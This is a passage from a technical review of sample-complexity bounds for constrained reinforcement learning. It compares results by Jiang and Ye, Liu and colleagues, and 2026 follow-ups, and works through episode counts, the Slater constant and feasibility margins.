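$$\frac{(S+K)^3SA}{\alpha^2\,\xi\,\sigma(1-\gamma)\min\{\sigma^2,(1-\gamma)^2\Delta\}}\cdot\frac{\log^2(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Apart from logarithms, the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The other quantities describe the particular problem:

- $\Delta$ is the smaller of $\delta_1^2$ and $\delta_2^2$. Here $\delta_1$ is the smallest positive loss in the best reward from banning some set of state-action pairs, and $\delta_2$ is the smallest positive change in the value of the dual programme, the version with multipliers as unknowns, from ignoring some set of constraints.
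- $\sigma$ is the smallest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix in the linear equations. If it is close to zero, small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the solution.
- $\xi$ is the smallest positive entry in the optimal occupancy measure. It is small if the optimal policy relies on a state and action that rarely occur.
- $\alpha$ is the smallest of the cost limits.

Jiang and Ye also assume that every state has a null action with zero cost, so the lowest achievable cost is 0. With a single constraint, $\zeta$ then equals the limit $\alpha$, and the factor $1/\alpha^2$ corresponds to $1/\zeta^2$. The assumption holds for a seller who can always decline an order, but not for a robot among moving obstacles that make some cost unavoidable.

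Jiang and Ye's rate of $1/\varepsilon$ is consistent with the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, which grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, partly because Jiang and Ye treat $\Delta$ as fixed while $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the hard family, the best gate is better than the others by only about $\varepsilon$, so $\delta_1$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ is at most of order $\varepsilon^2$. Jiang and Ye's bound is then at least of order $1/\varepsilon^3$, well above the lower bound.

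The two papers also prove different kinds of guarantee. Jiang and Ye allow the cost to exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. Their guarantee, like that of Bai and colleagues, holds on average over training runs, while the lower bound concerns a single run. This makes a large difference because errors in opposite directions largely cancel when averaged.

In the original two-action example, suppose that half of all training runs overestimate the cost of action 2 by 0.2 and the other half underestimate it by 0.2. The average probability of action 1 is then 0.4987, and the average loss in reward is only 0.0125, compared with 0.26 in a run with an overestimate. If the error halves to 0.1, which takes about four times as many samples, the average loss falls to 0.0031, a quarter of what it was. The average loss therefore shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, while the loss in an unlucky run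 shrinks only with the square root. (This simple learner isn't the algorithm of Jiang and Ye, but it has the same advantage from averaging.)

Jiang and Ye assume that the learner doesn't know the costs in advance. Under that assumption, even this easy example needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples for a single run. Suppose the cost of action 2 is either 1 or 0.8. If it is 1, strict feasibility requires $p$ to be at most 0.5. If it is 0.8, a reward within $\varepsilon=0.1$ of the best requires $p$ to be at least 0.514. The learner must therefore tell the two costs apart. For a smaller $\varepsilon$, the same argument works with proportionally closer costs, which take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to tell apart. A large $\Delta$ doesn't help, because the corners stay far apart as the costs get closer. Relaxed feasibility leads to the same rate, with costs about $3\varepsilon$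 apart.

An instance-dependent analysis could still reduce the other factors for a single run, either by replacing the worst-case exchange rate $H/\zeta$ with the actual value of a unit of cost or by reducing the number of state-action pairs that need accurate estimates. But someone who trains a system once and needs it to stay within the limit can't rely on the $1/\varepsilon$ rate.

The rate of Jiang and Ye also takes effect only at very high accuracy, at least as far as their bound shows. They point out that it depends more heavily on the number of states and on the horizon than the worst-case bound does. Without constraints, it is of order

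$$\frac{S^4A}{(1-\gamma)^4\xi\Delta}\cdot\frac{\log^2(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

compared with $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ in the worst case. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, and even if $\xi$ and $\Delta$ were both 1, the instance-dependent formula would give the smaller number only for $\varepsilon$ below about $2\times10^{-10}$, ignoring constants. The algorithm may do better than its bound, but the proof gives no reason to prefer it at ordinary accuracies.

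*Adaptive Resolving Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximations* (2025) extends the same approach to problems where the learner uses function approximation instead of a separate entry for every state. The method also finds an optimal corner first, then repeatedly solves linear equations with an adjusted right-hand side. Its bounds on reward and constraint errors again involve an expectation.

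Work on bandits, decision problems with no changing state, comes closer to the guarantee for a single run. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2023) studies how many samples a learner needs to identify the best policy with a chosen level of confidence when it knows the constraints. It derives a lower bound for each problem and shows that constraints can make the best policy easier to find, for example by ruling out a close competitor, or harder to find by making two policies nearly equal.

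*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) considers the harder case in which the learner must also estimate the constraints. In one of its examples, moving the constraint that limits the optimal policy by just 0.005 changes that policy and sharply increases the number of samples needed. The difficulty of a problem can therefore depend on constraint values the learner is still estimating, which makes it hard to know in advance whether a task is easy.

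## Learning by acting in the environment: the episode-count bounds

A simulator lets the learner sample every state and action equally often, but with online access the learner's policy determines which states it sees. Liu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) prove their relaxed and strict bounds for online access.

### What online access makes harder

Suppose a robot reaches a certain room in only one episode out of 1,000. Trying an action there 10,000 times takes 10,000 simulator queries but about 10 million real episodes. If no policy can reach the room more often, a rough estimate of what happens there is enough, because even a complete mistake changes a policy's expected reward by at most $H/1000$.

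A room that the robot could easily reach but avoids is a bigger problem. If a few unlucky episodes make the room look unrewarding or too costly, the robot stops going there and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. This can't happen to a learner with a simulator, because it samples every room equally often regardless of its estimates.

Online access also makes the data depend on the policy. A simulator learner fixes its number of samples in advance, and only its choice of policy depends on the results. An online agent uses past data to choose a policy, which then determines what data it collects next, so even its sample sizes depend on earlier random outcomes.

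Without a cost limit, backward induction limits this dependence. The estimated value of a state at step 6 depends on the estimated transitions from step 6 onwards, but not on those at step 5, so the samples from step 5 are fresh data for estimating the expected value after that step. A limit on total cost removes this separation. If step 5 costs more than expected, the agent has to incur less cost at step 6, so its behaviour there, and therefore the value of the states at step 6, depends on the samples from step 5.

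### The algorithm

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps an estimated model, solves it before every episode and updates it as data come in:

1. Start with an estimated total reward of $H$ and an estimated total cost of 0 for every policy.
2. Before each episode, run $T$ rounds of the same multiplier updates as in the simulator algorithm, using the estimated model and a shifted limit $b'$. The result is a mixture of $T$ policies.
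3. Follow this mixture for one episode and count the transitions.
4. Whenever the number of visits to some state, action and step has doubled, re-estimate the transition probabilities for that combination, using only the data since its last update.
5. After $K$ episodes, return the mixture of all the policies followed.

The estimates include a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate. If the current estimate for a state, action and step rests on $n$ samples, the bonus is

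$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\log(1/\delta')}{n}}+c_2\,\frac{H\log(1/\delta')}{n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the next state's estimated value, $\delta'=\delta/(200SAH^2K^2)$, and the constants are about 51 and 60. The algorithm adds a bonus to the reward and subtracts a matching bonus from the cost. With high probability, any fixed policy's estimated reward is then at least its true reward, and its estimated cost is at most its true cost.

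An action that the agent has rarely tried therefore has a high estimated reward and a low estimated cost, so the agent tries it. The bonus then shrinks, and if the action turns out to be bad, the agent moves on to others. Lowering the cost estimate also ensures that every policy that meets the limit $b'$ is still allowed in the estimated problem. But it makes the agent underestimate its policy's cost. Before the first update, every policy has an estimated cost of 0, so the limit excludes none of them.

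The shifted limit is

$$b'=b+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\;\text{ for relaxed feasibility},\qquad b'=b-\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}\;\text{ for strict feasibility}.$$

In the two-action example with a limit of 3, $H=10$, $\zeta=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this gives 3.25 and 2.95.

The model rarely changes because it is updated only when a count doubles. Once the agent has tried an action 1,024 times in a given state and step, it keeps the estimate computed then until the count reaches 2,048. A count can double only about 27 times in 100 million episodes. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the agent keeps 10,000 counts, so the model changes at most about 270,000 times. The multiplier loop restarts from 0 before every episode, so it produces the same mixture until the model changes. An implementation could skip these repeated runs.

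The computation would still be enormous. For relaxed feasibility, Liu and colleagues' method needs about as many rounds as the simulator algorithm, $10^8$ at $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Running that many rounds for each of 270,000 models would mean solving about $3\times10^{13}$ ordinary MDPs.

### Splitting the regret and the violation

To bound the regret, Liu and colleagues compare the agent with a reference policy $\pi'$, the best policy under the shifted limit in the true environment. Nobody needs to know this policy. It is useful in the proof because it doesn't depend on the data. Writing $\hat V$ for estimates that include the bonuses, the reward lost in episode $k$ is

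$$
V_r^*-V_r^{\pi^k}=\underbrace{V_r^*-V_r^{\pi'}}_{\text{shifted limit}}+\underbrace{V_r^{\pi'}-\hat V_r^{\pi'}}_{\text{bonus}}+\underbrace{\hat V_r^{\pi'}-\hat V_r^{\pi^k}}_{\text{multiplier loop}}+\underbrace{\hat V_r^{\pi^k}-V_r^{\pi^k}}_{\text{learning error}}.
$$

- **Shifted limit.** Under relaxed feasibility this term is at most 0, because the best policy within $b$ also meets the looser limit. Under strict feasibility, the exchange rate $H/\zeta$ applies, so tightening the limit by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$ loses at most $\varepsilon/2$ in reward.
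- **Bonus.** This term is at most 0, because the estimated reward of a fixed policy is at least its true reward.
- **Multiplier loop.** The reference policy meets the limit $b'$ in the estimated problem, so it can beat $\pi^k$ there only by the error of the loop. With multiplier cap $U$ and grid spacing $\varepsilon_1$, this is at most $UH/\sqrt T+2\varepsilon_1H\sqrt T$, which more rounds and a finer grid make negligible.
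- **Learning error.** The estimated reward of the policy that the agent follows is usually too high, because of the bonuses and errors in the model. Over $K$ episodes this adds up to at most $\tilde O(\sqrt{SAH^3K})$.

The excess cost splits in a similar way:

$$V_c^{\pi^k}-b=\underbrace{V_c^{\pi^k}-\hat V_c^{\pi^k}}_{\text{learning error}}+\underbrace{\hat V_c^{\pi^k}-b'}_{\text{multiplier loop}}+\underbrace{b'-b}_{\text{shifted limit}}.$$

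The learning error for the cost has the same bound as for the reward. The table shows the average effect of each source per episode.

| Source | Reward lost, relaxed | Reward lost, strict | Excess cost, relaxed | Excess cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted limit | none | up to $\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon/2$ | $-\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$ |
| Multiplier loop | negligible for large $T$ | negligible for large $T$ | negligible for large $T$ | negligible for large $T$ |
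| Learning error | $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$ |

### From averages to a number of episodes

The returned policy is the mixture of all $K$ training policies, so its shortfall in reward and its excess cost are exactly these averages. Under relaxed feasibility, the shifted limit uses up $\varepsilon/2$ of the permitted excess, and the learning error has to fit into what remains. Requiring $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$ to be of order $\varepsilon$ gives

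$$K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Under strict feasibility, the learning error has to be smaller than the tightening, so that the average excess is at most 0. Leaving the multiplier loop aside, this requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAH^3}{K}}\le\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right).$$

In the two-action example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the average learning error must be below 0.25 for relaxed feasibility and below 0.05 for strict feasibility. The second target is one-fifth of the first, so reaching it takes 25 times as many episodes.

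The strict result depends on letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Over $K$ episodes, the total learning error grows like $\sqrt K$, while the total slack from tightening the limit grows like $K$. The agent may exceed the limit in many early episodes, but with enough training the slack offsets those violations.

### Where the learning error comes from

The factor $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ comes from adding up the bonuses. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the smaller part of the bonus, the error at one step is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/n}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the sample sizes from the variances:

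$$\sum_{k,h}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{k,h}}{n_{k,h}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\frac{1}{n_{k,h}}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\mathrm{Var}_{k,h}}.$$

While the visit count of one combination of state, action and step rises from $m$ to $2m$, the agent uses an estimate based on $m/2$ samples. These $m$ visits add $m\cdot 2/m=2$ to the sum of $1/n$. Every doubling adds the same amount, and there are at most $\log_2K$ doublings, so all $SAH$ combinations together add at most $2SAH\log_2K$.

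As in the simulator analysis, the variances within an episode add up to only about $H^2$, so their sum over $K$ episodes is about $H^2K$. Bounding the variance by $H^2$ at each of the $H$ steps would give a looser $H^3K$. With the tighter bound, the product is $\sqrt{SAH\cdot H^2K}=\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

The correction terms are smaller than the leading term once $K$ exceeds about $SAH$, which is one episode for every combination of state, action and step. The bound therefore doesn't need the very long burn-in of some earlier methods. The hidden logarithm matters more, because it is raised to the fifth power inside the square root.

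### Why earlier analyses gave larger numbers

Liu and colleagues compare their result with DOPE, a 2022 algorithm that uses a known safe policy to stay within the limit in every episode. If $c_0$ is the expected cost of that safe policy, they give DOPE's regret as

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S^2AH^6K}}{b-c_0}\right).$$

Dividing by $K$ and setting the result equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $S^2AH^6/(\varepsilon^2(b-c_0)^2)$ episodes. The safe policy's cost is at least that of the lowest-cost policy, so $b-c_0$ is at most $\zeta$, and this number is at least $SH$ times the strict bound, or 1,000 times with 100 states and 10 steps.

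This isn't a fair contest between algorithms, because DOPE also guarantees safety during training. Its regret is an upper bound too, and the real regret may be lower. Part of the difference does come from a rough step in the proof, however. The DOPE analysis bounds the error in the next state's expected value by

$$H\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)-P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big|,$$

which assumes that every error in a transition probability pushes the value in the worst direction.

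Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely states and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. Each estimated probability is off by about 0.0008 on average, so the absolute errors add up to about 0.08. With $H=10$, the formula gives an error of 0.8. But overestimates for some states largely cancel underestimates for others. If the values of the next states were fixed in advance and lay between 0 and 10, the estimate of their average would typically be off by at most 0.05.

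Applying this step throughout an ordinary MDP gives a regret of $\tilde O(\sqrt{S^2AH^4K})$ instead of $\tilde O(\sqrt{SAH^3K})$. The extra $S$ comes from ignoring cancellation, and the extra $H$ from using the full range of values instead of their variance. DOPE's regret has a further factor of $H/(b-c_0)$, which has the same form as the exchange rate $H/\zeta$ between cost error and lost reward.

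The sharper analysis of UCBVI can't be applied directly because it assumes that the optimal policy's expected reward is at least as high as any other policy's from every state and at every step, which is not guaranteed under a cost limit.

Liu and colleagues instead adapt the technique from *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. With a fixed multiplier, each round of the loop is an ordinary problem, and backward induction restores the separation between steps. The multiplier depends on all the data, but it lies on a finite grid, so the proof can cover every possible value. The proof also covers every possible record of which batch of data each estimate uses. If the model changed after every episode, the number of records would grow exponentially with $K$. With doubling, the logarithm of that number is only about $SAH$ times some powers of $\log K$. The proof doesn't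 need the random noise that Vaswani and colleagues add to the rewards, because it never requires a clear gap between the best and second-best actions.

The written proof appears to have a gap here. Backward induction finds the best policy if the reward at each step is fixed. But the bonus at step 5, for example, depends on the spread of estimated values at step 6, and therefore on what the agent does at step 6. Two actions at step 6 could tie on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and still produce different spreads in the reward and in the cost. The better action then depends on the bonuses at step 5. Without a cost, this dependence is harmless because raising a later value never lowers an earlier one.

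Liu and colleagues treat the bonus as part of a fixed reward, both in this step and when they use linear programming to bound the multiplier. The bound may well be correct, and a different argument might prove it. A bonus that depends only on the number of visits would avoid the difficulty, but its usual analysis adds a factor of $H$ to the number of episodes.

### Do the bounds match what is possible?

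For relaxed feasibility, the matching lower bound comes from ordinary MDPs. If the limit is $b=H$, no policy can exceed it, so the CMDP is an ordinary MDP. Any lower bound for ordinary MDPs therefore also applies to CMDPs. The bound of Domingues and colleagues, $\Omega(SAH^3/\varepsilon^2)$, counts episodes and allows the transition probabilities to differ by step, just like the upper bound. If the upper bound holds, it is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

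For strict feasibility, Liu and colleagues take the lower bound from the discounted case and state that it "translates to" $\Omega(SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2))$ for episodic problems. They then argue that a lower bound for simulators also applies online, because a simulator can generate episodes. Their appendices don't include a proof of any episodic lower bound.

The translation depends on the unit of data. Replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ by $H$ in the bound of Vaswani and colleagues gives $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ transitions. An online algorithm that runs $K$ episodes uses $KH$ transitions. Even leaving aside the difference between discounting and a fixed horizon, the simulator argument therefore shows only that $K$ must be at least of order

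$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

which is a factor of $H$ below the upper bound.

As in the unconstrained case, the missing factor can come from transition probabilities that differ by step. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, point out that one can write a finite-horizon CMDP with a single transition table by making a copy of every state for each time step. This turns $S$ states into $SH$. Substituting $SH$ for $S$ in the discounted bound gives $SAH^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ transitions, or $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes. The same substitution gives the correct rate without a constraint:

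| Lower bound | Same transitions at every step, in transitions | Same transitions at every step, in episodes | Transitions that differ by step, in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Strict feasibility | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $SAH^4/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, without a separate proof |

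The substitution isn't a proof, because in a problem made of copied states the agent can visit each copy at most once per episode. In the hard problems of Vaswani and colleagues, it can stay in one state for many steps and test the same unknown probability each time.

A direct construction looks feasible. The unconstrained problems of Domingues and colleagues hide one favourable combination of departure time, leaf and action among about $SAH$ candidates. One could add a safe branch that earns nothing and lower the hidden combination's expected cost by $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. Since the good and bad outcomes differ in total cost by order $H$, this changes their probabilities by about $\varepsilon\zeta/H^2$. Detecting the change takes about $H^4/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes per candidate, or about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ in total.

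This sketch suggests that the claimed rate is right. A proof would still have to specify the exact rewards and costs and show that no algorithm can do better. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* gives a proof of this kind for long-run averages, which includes showing that the problems in its hard family have a Slater constant of exactly $\zeta$.

### The algorithm needs ζ, but not a safe policy

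The episode bounds hold without a known safe policy, although Liu and colleagues write in their discussion of related work that they build on "the assumption of a known safe policy and its true constraint value". The algorithm's only inputs are the sizes of the problem, the rewards and costs, the shifted limit, $\zeta$ and the settings for the bonuses and the multiplier loop. The proofs use the lowest-cost policy only as a point of comparison, and the agent never has to know or follow it.

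The same passage describes the violation as constant, which is true only if safe episodes may offset unsafe ones. With a fixed tightening $\Delta$, the bound on the cumulative violation is about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}-K\Delta$. This bound rises to a peak of $SAH^3/(4\Delta)$ and then falls to zero, so the violation stays bounded however long training continues.

For relaxed feasibility, the settings depend only on $H$ and $\varepsilon$, so the designer doesn't need to know $\zeta$ even though the pseudocode lists it. For strict feasibility, $\zeta$ determines the tightening and the cap on the multiplier. A designer who doesn't know $\zeta$ but has a safe policy can use the room that policy leaves, $b-c_0$, instead. If $\zeta=2$ and $b-c_0=0.5$, this substitution makes the bound 16 times as large.

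Liu and colleagues don't give a procedure for estimating $\zeta$ online. One could probably adapt Vaswani and colleagues' idea for simulators, since finding the lowest-cost policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Reaching an accuracy of order $\zeta$ would take about $SAH^3/\zeta^2$ episodes, a factor of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ fewer than the strict bound.

The paper contains no experiments, and its constants suggest that the algorithm would learn slowly. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 million episodes, the part of the bonus that shrinks like $1/n$ stays above $H$ until $n$, the number of samples of a given combination of state, action and step, reaches about 3,400. Until then, the estimates for that combination stay at their most favourable values, a reward of $H$ and a cost of 0. An episode visits only 10 of the 10,000 combinations, so collecting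 3,400 samples of each would take at least 3.4 million episodes. An implementation would presumably use smaller bonuses, but the proof wouldn't cover them.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Three papers from 2026 extend this work to other settings. None proves that fewer episodes suffice for the problem Liu and colleagues studied, or proves the missing lower bound with its full dependence on $S$, $A$ and $H$.

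In *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) assume that the transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features and allow the rewards to change between episodes. They prove bounds of $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^2H^3K})$ on both the regret and the cumulative violation, with safe episodes offsetting unsafe ones. The dependence on $H$ and $K$ is the same as in the tabular case and again comes from working with variances.

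Their multiplier update shrinks the multiplier towards zero instead of capping it, so the agent doesn't need to know $\zeta$. But the stated rate applies only when $d$ is at least of order $H^{7/2}/\zeta^2$. For $H=10$ and $\zeta=1$, this requires at least about 3,000 features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee for the last policy that training produces. They argue that people deploy a single policy and that good averages don't ensure a good final policy, because the multiplier updates can make the policies oscillate. In the tabular setting, they reduce the bound on the number of episodes from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-6}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the new bound by 64, compared with 4 for the mixture policy of Liu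 and colleagues.

Zuo and Stradi require the agent to meet the limit in every training episode and give it a safe policy with a known margin $d$ to start from. They prove a regret of

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta}+\frac{1}{d\,\zeta}\right),$$

leaving out the dependence on $S$, $A$ and $H$, together with a lower bound that matches in $K$, $d$ and $\zeta$. For small $\varepsilon$, this corresponds to $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ as in the strict bound. The margin of the starting policy affects only the term that doesn't grow with $K$, so a very cautious starting policy delays learning without making the long-run rate worse.

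Extra factors of the number of states $S$ and the horizon $H$ remain in the regret bound that Zuo and Stradi prove for an earlier algorithm, which keeps using the same safe policy. The bound's leading term is $H^2X\sqrt{AK}/d$, where $X$ counts a separate copy of each state for every step. Substituting $X=SH$ gives $\sqrt{S^2AH^6K}/d$, the same rate as DOPE's. Their problem is harder than that of Liu and colleagues, though, since an adversary chooses the losses and the agent has to learn the costs.

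## Working out how many episodes a task needs

Take a task with 20 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps, so total reward and total cost are each at most 10. The designer accepts a shortfall of $\varepsilon=1$ in reward, and the safest policy keeps the expected cost $\zeta=2$ below the limit. The leading terms of the bounds from Liu and colleagues are then

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{20\cdot5\cdot10^3}{1^2}=100{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}=\frac{20\cdot5\cdot10^5}{1^2\cdot2^2}=2{,}500{,}000$$

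episodes for relaxed and strict feasibility. At one episode a minute, that is ten weeks or almost five years. The table shows how the numbers change with the task.

| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Ratio $(H/\zeta)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H=10$, $\varepsilon=1$, $\zeta=2$ | 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 25 |
| $\zeta$ reduced to 0.5 | 100,000 | 40,000,000 | 400 |
| $\varepsilon$ halved to 0.5 | 400,000 | 10,000,000 | 25 |
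| $H$ doubled to 20 | 800,000 | 80,000,000 | 100 |
| $H$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ all doubled | 200,000 | 5,000,000 | 25 |

Doubling the horizon alone multiplies the number of episodes by 8 in the relaxed case and by 32 in the strict case. Much of this increase comes from holding $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ fixed while the totals grow. A shortfall of 1 is 10% of the largest possible reward at $H=10$ but only 5% at $H=20$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ grow in proportion to $H$, the number of episodes only doubles in both cases.

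### Ratios and totals

These totals leave out constants and logarithms, so their ratios are more informative than the totals themselves. The proof by Liu and colleagues includes the fifth power of $\log(SAHK/\delta)$. With $\delta=0.05$, including this factor raises the totals to about $10^{13}$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and $4\times10^{14}$ for strict feasibility, still without the constants. Both totals grow by a factor of more than 100 million, but the ratio between them only rises from 25 to about 39.

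A real task may need far fewer episodes than that, so the formulas are useful for comparing design choices, such as a looser limit or shorter episodes, but not for scheduling a training run.

To find out whether a particular run was long enough, the designer can test the policy it produced. Running a fixed policy for $n$ fresh episodes and averaging the cost gives an estimate that is at most $m$ too low, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

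$$n\ge\frac{H^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2m^2}.$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. For $m=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ it gives about 15,000 episodes, however many states and actions there are. Testing takes far fewer episodes than learning because it evaluates one policy instead of all of them. A designer who tests several candidates has to divide $\delta$ among them, which adds little to $n$. The test measures only the policy's cost, not how far its reward is from the best possible.

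### Zero violation as a smaller tolerance

Strict feasibility requires about as many episodes as relaxed feasibility with both tolerances set to $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. In the example this is $1\cdot2/10=0.2$, and

$$\frac{SAH^3}{0.2^2}=\frac{100{,}000}{0.04}=2{,}500{,}000.$$

The smaller tolerance alone doesn't prevent violations, because the policy may still exceed the limit by 0.2. The designer also has to lower the limit by as much as the tolerance. With a tolerance of $m$, the lower limit reduces the best reward by at most $Hm/\zeta$, and the algorithm may lose another $m$. The total loss is at most

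$$m\left(1+\frac{H}{\zeta}\right),$$

which equals $\varepsilon$ when $m=\varepsilon\zeta/(H+\zeta)$. Here $m$ is 1/6 and the number of episodes is 3.6 million, the same order as the strict bound. Any algorithm with a relaxed guarantee can therefore provide a strict one, as long as the designer knows $\zeta$ or a lower bound on it.

By these bounds, relaxed feasibility needs fewer episodes than zero violation only if the acceptable excess cost is clearly larger than $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. Suppose the designer accepts a reward shortfall of 1 but an excess cost of only 0.2. The same episodes must meet both tolerances, so the smaller one determines the number, which is again 2.5 million. That many episodes would also be enough for zero violation.

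### Accepting an excess, lowering the limit or paying for strictness

Lowering the limit by a margin gives the designer options between the two standards. Every policy in the next table stays within the true limit with high probability. The last column assumes that a unit of cost is worth 2.5 units of reward, as in the two-action example, where $H=10$ and $\zeta=2$. In the worst case, it is worth $H/\zeta=5$ units.

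| Margin and tolerance $m$ | Episodes | Reward lost, worst case | Reward lost at 2.5 per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 400,000 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 1,600,000 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.167 | 3,600,000 | 1 | 0.58 |

A margin of 1 avoids violations without any extra data, but the policy could lose 6 of a possible 10 in reward. At the milder exchange rate, a margin of about 0.29 keeps the loss to 1 and requires about 1.2 million episodes, a third of the worst-case number.

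The designer can roughly estimate the actual exchange rate between reward and cost from a relaxed run by averaging the multiplier over the later rounds. This average is a reasonable guess at how much reward one more unit of allowed cost would bring. It understates the reward lost to a large margin, because each further reduction of the limit lowers the reward by at least as much as the one before. A better method is to solve the estimated model again with several lower limits and compare the rewards, which takes computing time but no new episodes.

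The best option depends on where the limit came from. If someone chose a round number, such as 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, exceeding it slightly probably does no more harm than meeting it exactly, so relaxed feasibility is enough. If the limit comes from a regulation or a contract, and the solved model shows that a margin reduces reward only a little, lowering the limit given to the algorithm respects the original limit with the fewest episodes. Strict feasibility makes sense, despite needing more episodes, when the limit is firm and a wide margin would reduce reward so much that the system would be useless.

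Changing the task can also be easier than running the extra episodes that zero violation requires. A better braking system that raises $\zeta$ from 0.5 to 2 would reduce the number of episodes needed by 37.5 million.

### When ζ is unknown

The designer picks $\varepsilon$, and the model fixes $S$, $A$ and $H$, but $\zeta$ depends on transition probabilities that nobody knows yet. The only harm in underestimating $\zeta$ is that the designer runs more episodes than the task needs.

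Overestimating $\zeta$ can break the guarantee. Suppose $H=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ and the true $\zeta$ is 0.5, but the designer enters 2. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues then tightens the limit by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)=0.1$, which can lower the reward by up to $10\cdot0.1/0.5=2$, twice the permitted shortfall. The cap on the multiplier may also be too low to enforce the limit. Liu and colleagues show that the optimal multiplier is at most $H/(\zeta-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the tightening. With the wrong value, this bound is about 5.3, so a designer might set the cap at twice that, 10.5. But the optimal multiplier could be as large as $10/0.4=25$.

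With a simulator, the designer can estimate $\zeta$ using the procedure of Vaswani and colleagues, which halves a guess until the estimate of $\zeta$ is at least nine times the guess. The estimate is off by at most the guess. If the largest total is 10, the guesses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. If the true $\zeta$ is 2, the estimate at a guess of 0.313 is at most 2.31, which is below the 2.81 required to stop. At the next guess, 0.156, the estimate is between 1.84 and 2.16, which is above the required 1.41, so the procedure stops.

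The leading term for this procedure is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2}=\frac{100\cdot1{,}000}{4}=25{,}000$$

transitions, or 1% of the leading term for finding a strictly feasible policy with a simulator. Adding up $SAH^3$ divided by the square of each of the seven guesses gives about 5.5 million instead, because the last guess is much smaller than $\zeta$. The strict algorithm has large constants too. Its proof requires the cost to within 0.004 here, which takes about 6 billion transitions by the same count, so estimating $\zeta$ remains a small part of the total.

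Anyone who implements the procedure should correct two details. As printed, it returns the estimated total, but the proof uses the distance between that total and the limit. The stopping rule also takes the absolute value of this distance, so if the lowest achievable cost were 2 above the limit, the procedure would stop and return a $\zeta$ of about 2 for a problem with no solution. Keeping the sign of the distance avoids this. The theorem allows the estimate to be up to 20% too high, so a cautious designer would divide it by 1.2. The result is then at least two-thirds of the true value, and the strict bound grows by a factor of at most 2.25.

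The procedure needs a generative model because it samples every state and action equally often. For online learners, some papers assume that $\zeta$ is known. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), which studies long-run averages, assumes that the learner knows $\zeta$ but doesn't know a policy that satisfies the constraints by that margin. Designers are more likely to know a cautious policy than to know $\zeta$.

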